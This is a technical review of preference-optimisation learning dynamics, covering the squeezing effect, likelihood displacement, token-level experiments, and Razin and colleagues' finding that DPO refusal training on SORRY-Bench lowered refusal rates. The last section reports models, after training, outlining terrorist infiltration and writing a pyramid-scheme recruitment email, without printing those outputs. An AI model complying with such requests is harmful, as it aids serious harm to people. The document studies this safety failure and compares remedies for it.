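When DPO pushes down the rejected response, it also changes the probabilities of responses that resemble neither response in the pair. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax. If training pushes down a token that is already unlikely, most other tokens also lose probability, while the token that was already most likely gains probability. They call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why chosen responses lose probability.

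The squeezing effect is certain when the rejected response is pushed down and nothing else is changed. DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can cancel the effect, so it is less clear how much of the decline in the chosen response's probability is due to squeezing.

### Three factors in one update

Ren and Sutherland ask how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions for another. Call the training example's prompt $x_u$ and the other prompt $x_o$. If the output is a single token and the step size $\eta$ is small, the log-probabilities of all tokens after $x_o$ change by approximately

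$$\Delta \ln \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u).$$

The three factors, read from right to left, are:

- $\mathcal{G}$, the direction of the loss. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training example. For SFT on a token $y$ it is $p - e_y$, where $p$ lists the current probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for $y$ and 0 for every other token. The minus sign in the formula means that the logit of $y$ rises and all others fall in proportion to their probabilities.
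- $\mathcal{K}$, the similarity between the examples. It consists of inner products between the gradients of the two examples' logits and determines how far a change for $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the current prediction. It converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly. In language models, responses can be similar in this way without being similar in meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT responses, even when their content had little in common.

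For longer responses, the formula sums the contributions of all tokens, and $\mathcal{K}$ compares contexts, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. DPO contributes one term that pushes the chosen response up and another that pushes the rejected response down, both with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. This decomposition is a more detailed version of gradient entanglement, since it shows how the probabilities of all other tokens change as well as the net effect on one response.

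The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly for the digits, but for language models they could only track a lower bound, because calculating $\mathcal{K}$ takes too much compute. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren adds that the analysis mostly considers the size of $\mathcal{K}$, although $\mathcal{K}$ can also change the direction of an update.

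### How a downward push moves probability to the likeliest token

To isolate the softmax, Ren and Sutherland keep the hidden embedding fixed and train only the last layer. A step that pushes down token $y$ then changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = s\,(p - e_y),$$

where $s$ is the step size times the squared length of the hidden embedding. The logit of $y$ falls by $s(1-p_y)$, and every other logit rises by $s$ times that token's probability. The likeliest token therefore gets the largest rise. Ren's thesis offers an intuition for this. A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the softmax denominator grows, and raising the likeliest token's logit increases the denominator most.

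Ren and Sutherland prove that the pushed token always loses probability and that the likeliest of the other tokens always gains some. They also describe several trends that hold in most cases:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose.
- If one token has most of the probability, nearly all the others lose.
- The rarer the pushed token is, the more the other tokens lose.
- Larger steps and larger hidden embeddings strengthen all of this.

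Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and their logits are free parameters, with $s = 1$. Pushing down the last token changes the logits by +0.80, +0.15, +0.04 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.780, 0.174, 0.042 and 0.004, and dividing by their sum, 2.000, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the result of pushing down the first or second token instead.

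| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Last token pushed down | 0.890 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| First token pushed down | 0.743 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Second token pushed down | 0.939 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.005 |

When training pushes down the last token, that token's probability falls by only 0.008, but the first token's rises by 0.090. Most of that gain comes from the second and third tokens, which lose almost half their probability even though the loss has no term for them. When training pushes down the first token, all three others gain probability.

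For small steps, a little algebra gives the exact dividing line. A token $i$ other than the pushed token $y$ gains probability if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

The sum of squares in this example is 0.664. If training pushes down the last token, the threshold is 0.654, and only the first token is likely enough to exceed it. If training pushes down the first token, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability. The threshold is higher when the distribution is more concentrated, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the pushed-down token is less likely, because less is subtracted from that sum.

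The squeezing effect can occur even when the pushed token isn't very rare. When training pushes down the second token, the threshold is still 0.514, and the third and last tokens lose about half their probability. The first token gains more than it does when training pushes down the last token, because the second token has more probability to lose. This is an exception to another trend that Ren and Sutherland describe, in which the most likely token gains more when the pushed token is rarer.

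They also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly across the others. They then used a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and class 11 was the most likely. Pushing down class 11 moved probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* later repeated these experiments and also found extreme squeezing when the class being pushed down was unlikely.

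### Why off-policy rejected responses are riskier

On-policy responses consist mostly of tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, so pushing these responses down should cause less squeezing than pushing down text from other sources.

The four-token example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the model itself samples the token that training pushes down. In 80% of cases this is the first token, whose logit falls by 0.20. In the other 20% it is another token, and the first token's logit rises by 0.80. The average change is zero for this logit and for every other. If the pushed-down token instead comes from another source that always picks the last token, the first token's logit rises by 0.80 every time. With real on-policy data the cancellation is only approximate, because a rater picks the rejected response as the worse of two samples.

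DPO's weight on each pair doesn't prevent the problem. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same decomposition to models that take images and text, attributes this to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from good ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but the weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress their noisy gradients. Another reason may be that the margin measures change from the reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of $\beta/2$, even if its rejected response is already extremely unlikely.

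Evidence on the chosen response's probability is mixed. It fell in Pang's largely on-policy GSM8K runs. In Yan's runs, it fell slightly when both responses were on-policy and rose somewhat otherwise, the opposite of what squeezing would suggest. On-policy data may therefore reduce squeezing without stopping the decline.

### Experiments with Pythia and Qwen1.5

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 random preference pairs, either from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked responses outside the preference pairs, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

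The chosen response often became more likely at first, but its probability then fell, more slowly than that of the rejected response. The other tracked responses lost probability too. Their order fits the decomposition:

- The chosen response fell more slowly than its rewordings, because only the chosen response itself gets a direct upward push.
- The rejected response fell faster than its rewordings.
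- Rewordings of the chosen response fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, although the model had trained on neither.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked at the greedy token, the most likely next token, at each position of the chosen response, given the prompt and the response's preceding tokens. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from about −130 to −90. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that the greedy tokens' log-probability also rose when the preceding text was random words, so the model became more confident even on text very different from the chosen responses.

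Each greedy token is the most likely continuation of the chosen response up to that point, not of the preceding greedy tokens. Together, the greedy tokens therefore don't form a response that the model would write, and they may not even be grammatical. The increase shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as squeezing predicts, but not that pushing down the rejected responses caused this, because the measurement also includes the effect of pushing up the chosen responses.

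Another experiment varied the amount of SFT before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. All tracked responses lost probability much faster once DPO began, even scrambled words that had little in common with either response. The fall was steeper after ten epochs of SFT than after one. Ren and Sutherland argue that longer SFT on the chosen responses concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected responses less likely, which strengthens the squeezing effect. Other groups also saw steeper declines after SFT, which fits this explanation. But the KL argument also predicts that the chosen responses will decline after SFT, so their decline doesn't show that squeezing is the cause.

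### SFT on both responses before DPO

If the trouble comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before ordinary DPO. The baseline had SFT on the chosen responses only.

The change weakened the squeezing effect. During DPO, the chosen response and the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly than in the baseline. On the Anthropic data, the log-probability of the greedy tokens dropped at the start of DPO and ended well below the baseline's. The rejected responses were now among the model's most likely outputs, so pushing them down was similar to pushing down the first token in the four-token example.

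To see whether the model's answers improved, they trained Qwen1.5-1.8B both ways on the Anthropic data, with two epochs of SFT, and generated answers to 1,000 test prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then judged which model's answer was more helpful. The table shows how often the model that had SFT on both responses won.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
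| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model with SFT on both responses lost slightly more often than it won, as expected after training on worse answers. At every later stage it won more often than it lost, most clearly after four epochs. The size of the improvement varied by judge, and Claude's judgments showed almost no difference after two epochs. Ren and Sutherland left out degenerate answers, such as endless repetitions of a phrase. Both models produced some of these, but the model with SFT on both responses produced fewer.

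This is the most direct test of the explanation, because it changes how likely the rejected responses are without changing the DPO stage. It still can't distinguish squeezing from gradient entanglement, because a rejected response's gradient tends to shrink as its tokens become more likely, so entanglement also predicts a slower fall in the chosen response's probability. The extra SFT also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from, which may have affected the win rates in other ways.

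Deliberately training a model on rejected responses is risky if they contain harmful material. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes the method as generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one. For other data, it suggests removing sensitive content first, or running SFT before DPO on a variety of acceptable answers so that the model spreads its probability more evenly.

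### How the upward push can cancel squeezing

The four-token example leaves out the chosen response. Suppose that both responses are single tokens after the same prompt and that the logits are free. Adding the upward push on the chosen token $y^+$ to the downward push on the rejected token $y^-$ gives

$$\Delta z = s\,(e_{y^+} - p) + s\,(p - e_{y^-}) = s\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}).$$

The probabilities $p$ cancel, so the most likely token's logit no longer gets an extra rise. The chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's logit falls, and all others stay the same, so the chosen token must gain probability.

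If the third token is chosen and the last one rejected, a step with $s = 1$ changes the four probabilities from 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.753, 0.141, 0.102 and 0.003. The downward push alone would have roughly halved the third token's probability, but the two together more than double it and lower the probability of the most likely token.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation in an appendix and credit Razin and colleagues with pointing it out. *Gradient-Gated DPO* cites the small classifier as a case where both the chosen and rejected responses lose probability, without accounting for the cancellation. But the classifier experiments apply only one push at a time, so they contain no pair of chosen and rejected responses.

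In longer responses, the cancellation stops after the two texts diverge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives the example of a chosen response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The updates for "I" cancel completely. "Think" and "don't" follow the same text, so the softmax terms cancel there as well. But "believe" follows "I don't", which never occurs in the chosen response, so nothing offsets the squeezing there.

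Once the prefixes diverge, squeezing can lower the chosen response's probability only if it carries over to that response's contexts through shared parameters. The decomposition captures this carryover in $\mathcal{K}$. If every context had its own free logits, the squeezing after "I don't" would not affect what the model predicts after "I think", and the chosen response would still gain probability.

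Shared parameters can also lower the chosen response's probability when there is no net squeezing. In Razin's one-token experiments and in the example with "a b" and "a c", the softmax terms cancel, but the chosen response can still lose probability. Squeezing can therefore cause displacement but is not necessary for it.

### From one step to a whole training run

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* argues that squeezing builds up over many pairs. Training on a pair strongly pushes up the probability of its chosen response, while the rejected response in that pair pushes it down more weakly. The rejected responses in all the other pairs each add a little squeezing. Together they eventually outweigh the upward push, especially late in training, when the rejected responses have become very unlikely.

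This account assumes that upward pushes have local effects and downward pushes have global ones. The softmax formula alone doesn't justify this distinction, because an upward push on an unlikely token lowers the most likely token's logit by exactly as much as an equal downward push raises it. The chosen responses in other pairs could therefore offset much of the squeezing from the rejected responses in those pairs, unless the chosen and rejected responses occur in sufficiently different contexts.

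In the thesis, Ren tested the idea on a toy model with 16 tokens, which predicts each token from the previous one. Ren trained it on random sequences, raising the probability of some and lowering that of others of equal length. The model's predictions became flatter when training only raised probabilities, but noticeably more concentrated when it did both, so the pairing did not prevent concentration. However, both sets of sequences came from the same random source, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the model may have become more confident by learning chance differences between them.

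*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) accepts that the squeezing effect describes a single downward push, but objects to extending it to a whole DPO run, because the model keeps changing and the upward pushes may alter the result. Tracking log-probabilities can't settle the question, because they reflect the combined effect of the upward and downward pushes.

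They therefore measured the two parts of the DPO loss separately. After training, they had the model answer new prompts and treated these final answers as the destination of the run. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated, for each part $\mathcal{L}$ of the loss,

$$\delta = \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\, \nabla \mathcal{L} \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the final answers. If $\delta$ is positive, a small step on that part of the loss makes the final answers more likely. The score closely tracked the actual effect of single steps.

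For Pythia 2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the result depended on the prompts. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the push on the chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers, while the push on the rejected ones had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the push on the chosen responses again moved the model towards its final answers at first, while the push on the rejected ones moved it away from them. These effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late change on the Anthropic prompts.

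The push on the rejected responses favoured the model's final answers only on the less familiar prompts, and only late in training. If squeezing steadily determined what the model ends up saying, the push should have favoured those answers on both kinds of prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained models with downward pushes alone, as in some unlearning methods, the pushes consistently moved the models towards their final answers, which suggests that the upward pushes explain the difference. But the measurements don't show how the probability of the chosen responses changed, so squeezing could still contribute to its decline.

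The push on the rejected responses was also useful early in training, when it worked against the final answers. Removing it then lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the push on the chosen responses later. Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted weight from the chosen to the rejected responses during training, which improved win rates over ordinary DPO for Pythia 2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3 8B. This improvement is hard to explain if squeezing dominates late in training, because the rejected responses are least likely then and a stronger push on them should do the most damage.

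## Where the lost probability goes

When a chosen response becomes less likely, other responses must gain probability, and the squeezing effect suggests that the most likely of them gains the most. In experiments with one-token answers, the probability usually went to another spelling of the chosen answer. Sometimes it went to an answer with the opposite meaning, mostly early in training. Much less is known about longer responses, because nobody can list all the texts that might gain probability.

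### Experiments with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues took the prompts for their one-token experiments from 1,000 Persona statements, some of which express the view that the ends justify the means. They first trained the models for one epoch of SFT on one-word answers, using "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" for statements expressing that view and words such as "Yes" or "Sure" for the rest.

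Each DPO run then took 100 steps on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. Razin and colleagues did ten runs per model and token pair, each with a randomly drawn prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, which left at least five runs in every setting. They repeated the experiment without SFT, and again with IPO instead of DPO.

The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. Notable tokens that gained probability but have a different meaning are in brackets.

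| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO after SFT | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 (Yes) | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 (Yes, Sure) |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 (Something) | 0.07 → 0.06 (Perhaps) |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 (yes, Yeah) | 0.46 → 0.36 (Yes) | 0.62 → 0.59 (Yeah, Sure) |
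| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 (Maybe, No, Never) | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 (Maybe, Perhaps) |

The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every setting, so neither SFT nor the exact DPO loss is necessary for it to fall. Some of the drops with IPO are tiny, but those runs used a learning rate ten times lower.

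When "Yes" was chosen over "No", the gains went almost entirely to other forms of "yes", such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which are separate tokens. In Llama 3 8B after SFT, these variants held about 97% of the probability by step 100. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability in seven of the nine settings where the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, but in only two of the nine where they had opposite meanings.

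The gains in opposite answers were mostly short-lived. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40 after five DPO steps, and "Yes" was among the three largest gainers in all eight usable runs. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a space in front had about 99% of the probability, so the model was giving the right answer again. The same happened more slowly with IPO, where "Yes" was up by 0.50 at step 25 and "no" was up by 0.94 at step 100.

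In Gemma-2B, how often the same pair of tokens led to such gains depended on the setting. With DPO after SFT, "yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability by step 5 in two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one, while "No" itself had gained 0.82 on average. Without SFT, "Yes" was among the top three in seven of ten runs, but "No" had overtaken it by step 25. With IPO, "Yeah" was among the top three in eight of ten runs at step 5, but by step 100 the top three were all forms of "no".

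At the end of training, the gains in these runs were mostly benign. The early gains still matter, because ordinary DPO trains on each pair only a few times and might stop while the wrong answer is still more likely. But they are weaker evidence of lasting harm than they appear to be from the table alone.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

Razin and colleagues' second theorem describes which tokens gain when a model trains on one pair of one-token responses. It uses the same simplified model as their first theorem. For any token $z$ other than the chosen and rejected ones,

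$$\text{rate of change of } \ln \pi_\theta(z\mid x) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle + c,$$

where $W_z$ is the token's unembedding, $W_+$ and $W_-$ are those of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $c$ is the same for every such $z$. The hidden embedding moves in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, so the tokens whose unembeddings point furthest in that direction gain most in log-probability.

This direction depends as much on the rejected token as on the chosen one. Suppose each token's unembedding has two coordinates, where the first measures how negative the answer is and the second measures how natural it is as a plain reply to a yes-or-no question. "Never" is more negative than "No" but less natural as a reply, so when "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, $W_+ - W_- = (2, 1) - (3, -1) = (-1, 2)$. The last column assumes a hidden embedding of (0, 1), which gives "Yes" and "No" a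 probability of 47% each.

| Token | Unembedding | Inner product with (−1, 2) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0 | −1.0 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (3, −1) | −5 | −8.0 |
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | 4 | +2.0 |

Moving the hidden state away from "Never" makes the model's answer less negative, which favours "Yes". This movement doesn't raise the chosen token's logit, because that token's unembedding is orthogonal to the direction of movement.

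If "Yes" were the rejected token instead, the direction would be (4, 0). Its inner product with "Never" is 12, so probability would go to "Never", another negative answer. This may be why opposite answers gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. If the opposite answer is the rejected token, training directly lowers its probability.

Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, and no single one represents negativity, but Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that directions in this space often encode meaning. They also split $W_+ - W_-$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six combinations of model and token pair, so tokens unrelated to the chosen one could gain probability.

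However, the split doesn't predict which gains will be harmful. For "No" over "Never", the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B and 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, yet "Yes" gained probability far more consistently in OLMo-1B in the DPO runs after SFT. A better test would be to rank the whole vocabulary by inner product before training and compare that ranking with the measured gains.

When a model is trained on several prompts, the chosen tokens of other pairs can gain probability as well, because training on one prompt also affects similar ones. This is harmless if the prompts call for the same answer, but not if one calls for "Yes" and the other for "No".

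### Evidence on responses outside the dataset

For full responses, researchers have mostly asked whether probability leaves the dataset, without identifying which responses gain it. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. They added the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair and tracked the logarithm of the sum, which fell steadily under DPO. They concluded that probability had moved to responses outside the dataset.

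The conclusion is arithmetically correct, but we can infer little from it about the model's behaviour. Long responses have such tiny probabilities that even if both responses in a pair fell to zero, all the others together would gain almost nothing. Nearly all the probability is on responses outside the dataset before training starts, so changes in behaviour depend on how training moves probability among those responses.

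Cho and colleagues expect responses similar to the chosen and rejected ones to lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland's measurements support this, since rewordings of both responses became less likely in their DPO runs. Together, these similar responses could lose much more probability than the two original responses ever had, but we still can't tell from this which responses gain it.

In small artificial problems, researchers can track the probability of every response. Xu and colleagues trained a network that chooses among eight responses to each of eight prompts, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses rewards that were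 too high, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model kept their probabilities low.

Yan and colleagues say that the lost probability disperses randomly among unseen responses. In their toy network, the eight responses used in training started at 0.12 each, which left about 0.02 for each of the two unseen ones. The unseen responses gained probability, so the lost probability went to the outputs that had been least likely. An experiment with only two unseen responses can't show whether the dispersal is random, and Razin's theorem suggests that it isn't.

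The most direct evidence from a large model comes from programming. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems from CodeContests. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT but none after one epoch of DPO, when many of its outputs were meaningless code. Xu and colleagues don't report log-probabilities for the chosen programs, so the collapse may have had causes other than displacement.

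### Comparing the predicted destinations

Three predictions are therefore in play, and each calls for a different measurement.

| Predicted destination | Basis | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The output that was already likeliest | Squeezing effect | Record the likeliest output before training and track its log-probability |
| Outputs aligned with $W_+ - W_-$ | Razin's theorem | Calculate inner products before training and compare them with the gains |
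| Unseen outputs in general | Probabilities sum to one | Sample responses from the trained model and judge them |

The first two differ partly because they measure gains differently. Razin's theorem concerns log-probabilities. For a small step, the change in a token's probability is its current probability times the change in its log-probability. A likely token with only moderate alignment can therefore gain much more probability at first than a very rare token that is well aligned.

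Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and its log-probability grows at rate 1, while a second token has a probability of 0.001 and its log-probability grows at rate 4. The first token gains more probability initially. If the rates stayed constant, the second would overtake it after 1.9 units of time, when $e^{3t} = 300$. This could explain why "Yes" led early in OLMo-1B and "no" led later, although the rates in a real model change during training.

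The first two predictions agree when the most likely output is also the best aligned. That output is also unseen, unless it is one of the two responses in the pair. The first two predictions can also conflict, as they did in Llama 3 8B, where "Yes" reached a probability of 0.99 and then lost nearly all of it to variants that had been rare.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* that if a DPO step lowers the chosen response's probability, the lost probability flows mainly to the output that was already most likely. This can't hold in general. If the most likely token has almost the same unembedding as the chosen one, moving the hidden embedding affects both almost equally, so the most likely token also loses probability, which must go to other tokens.

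Their experiment doesn't test this claim either. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used five correct ones as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left the model's most likely answer out of the rejected set and tracked it separately. Its log-probability rose during DPO, but so did the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The run therefore shows that DPO can make an answer outside the pairs more likely, but it doesn't show where probability goes when the chosen answers lose it.

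*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the probability of several types of response for 500 training examples about code. All of these types lost probability under DPO, and the rejected responses and their variants lost the most, while the sequence of greedy tokens gained probability. This repeats Ren and Sutherland's greedy-token result in another domain, with the same limitations.

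### Why harmless and harmful gains are hard to tell apart in long responses

Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to responses of any length. How fast a response $z$ gains probability then depends on the unembedding of its first token and on the inner products between the hidden embeddings of $z$ and those of the chosen and rejected responses, each with a coefficient, as in the theorem about the chosen response. The formula is exact within the simplified model, and one can evaluate it for any given $z$.

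It is hard to generalize about which responses gain probability. The CHES score was possible because most of the corresponding coefficients for the chosen response were positive. For an arbitrary response, Razin and colleagues don't know which signs are typical, so closeness to the chosen response could raise or lower its probability. They can conclude only that sharing an opening with the chosen response generally raises a response's probability and sharing one with the rejected response lowers it. A shared opening doesn't determine what the rest of a response says, since two responses that both begin "I think" can give opposite advice.

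The preference data don't determine where the lost probability goes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that the DPO loss has no explicit signal to raise good responses that are missing from the dataset. Training still raises some unseen responses because all responses share the model's parameters, so the paper goes too far in concluding that DPO has no mechanism for making missing good responses more likely. But these gains depend on how the model represents the responses, and a good answer and a bad one can have similar representations.

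For now, the practical way to find out where the lost probability goes is to sample responses from the trained model and judge them. This is easier for unsafe requests than for open-ended ones.

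## How refusal training can make a model refuse less

To study displacement in full responses, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. Both models ended up refusing these requests far less often.

### The SORRY-Bench experiment

The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues chose them because developers often run preference training on a model that is already partly aligned. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Its base set has 450 prompts, of which 435 were usable. About 370 were used for training and 65 for testing.

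The experiment had five steps, carried out separately for each model:

1. The model wrote two answers to every prompt.
2. A judge model published with SORRY-Bench labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If exactly one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model called PairRM picked the chosen one.
4. The model trained on these pairs with DPO for one epoch, which comes to about 12 updates.
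5. The model answered the prompts again and the judge counted the refusals.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama (from about 275 refusals to about 124). The drops on the test prompts were similar.

Before DPO, Gemma twice refused to describe how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO, it wrote an outline covering recruitment, training and logistics. Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote one after DPO.

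Nothing in the experiment was meant to keep the models helpful, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain these results.

### Why two refusals can favour compliance

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On these pairs, DPO trains the model to prefer one refusal over another, but not to prefer refusing over complying. Razin and colleagues compare this to their one-token experiments, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" temporarily made "Yes" more likely.

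Llama's two refusals to the pyramid scheme request show how similar such answers can be. Both open by declining, mention the scheme and close with the same offer to help with something else. Their hidden embeddings are probably similar too, so reducing the probability of the rejected refusal also reduces the probability of the chosen one and other refusals like it. Compliant answers are less affected and gain probability.

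A moderate shift is enough to change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, so the odds of refusing are 9 to 1. If training lowers the log-probability of every refusal by 2 relative to the compliant answers, the odds drop to 1.2 to 1 and the model refuses 55% of the time.

Llama's data must have contained few pairs that contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. If the training answers were refusals as often as the evaluation answers were, at most about 9% of the pairs contained one of each, and at least 21% contained two compliant answers. These figures are rough because Razin and colleagues sampled the training answers at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied.

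Some of the preference pairs contain two compliant answers, which complicates Razin and colleagues' claim that they trained the models solely to refuse. In these pairs, the chosen response is itself unsafe, and DPO raises its probability relative to that of another unsafe answer.

### Training on one type of pair

To find out which pairs caused the drop, Razin and colleagues trained both models only on pairs with two refusals, and separately only on pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases the chosen responses lost probability and refusal rates fell, as they had with the full dataset.

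The result for pairs of refusals fits the explanation well. The result for pairs of non-refusals is harder to explain, because if probability moved to the opposite kind of answer, the model should have refused more. Such a reversal isn't necessary under the theory, since which responses gain probability depends on the difference between the two embeddings, and that difference could favour other compliant answers. Another possible explanation is that many kinds of further training weaken refusal behaviour. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT on seemingly harmless data had this effect.

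Neither the tie-breaking rule nor the exact loss seems to matter much. Picking the chosen response at random when both answers were of the same type led to similar results, and so did training with the IPO loss.

### Filtering, an SFT term and human-labelled data

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Filtering:** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly.
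- **SFT term:** They kept all pairs but added a loss that rewards a high probability of the chosen response.
- **Human-labelled data:** They replaced the models' own answers with answers from SORRY-Bench, which a varied set of models had written and human raters had labelled. The chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one never was.

Filtering, human-labelled data and the SFT term all prevented the drop in refusal rates, and the first two raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs.

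| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| All pairs with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

Filtering made the models refuse more often. The chosen responses still lost a lot of probability, but this no longer led to compliance. The SFT term raised the chosen responses' probability but improved refusal rates less than filtering did. The size of the decline in the chosen responses' probability is therefore a poor guide to how safe the model becomes.

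A response's log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording, so it can fall much further than the log-probability of refusing in any wording. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, a drop of only 0.8 in the log-probability of refusing. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 48.1. Most of that drop must come from changes in how the model words its answers, which can happen without changing whether it refuses.

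Filtering probably worked because it favoured pairs in which the rejected response is an unsafe answer. In Llama's data, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, and filtering kept the low-scoring pairs. On pairs where the unsafe answer is rejected, DPO directly lowers the probability of complying, much as it lowered the probability of "No" when "Yes" was preferred. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

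If both answers in a pair comply, the SFT term raises the probability of the unsafe answer that PairRM picked, a problem that filtering mostly avoids. This may be one reason why the SFT term did worse than filtering, although Razin and colleagues had tuned its strength to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts.

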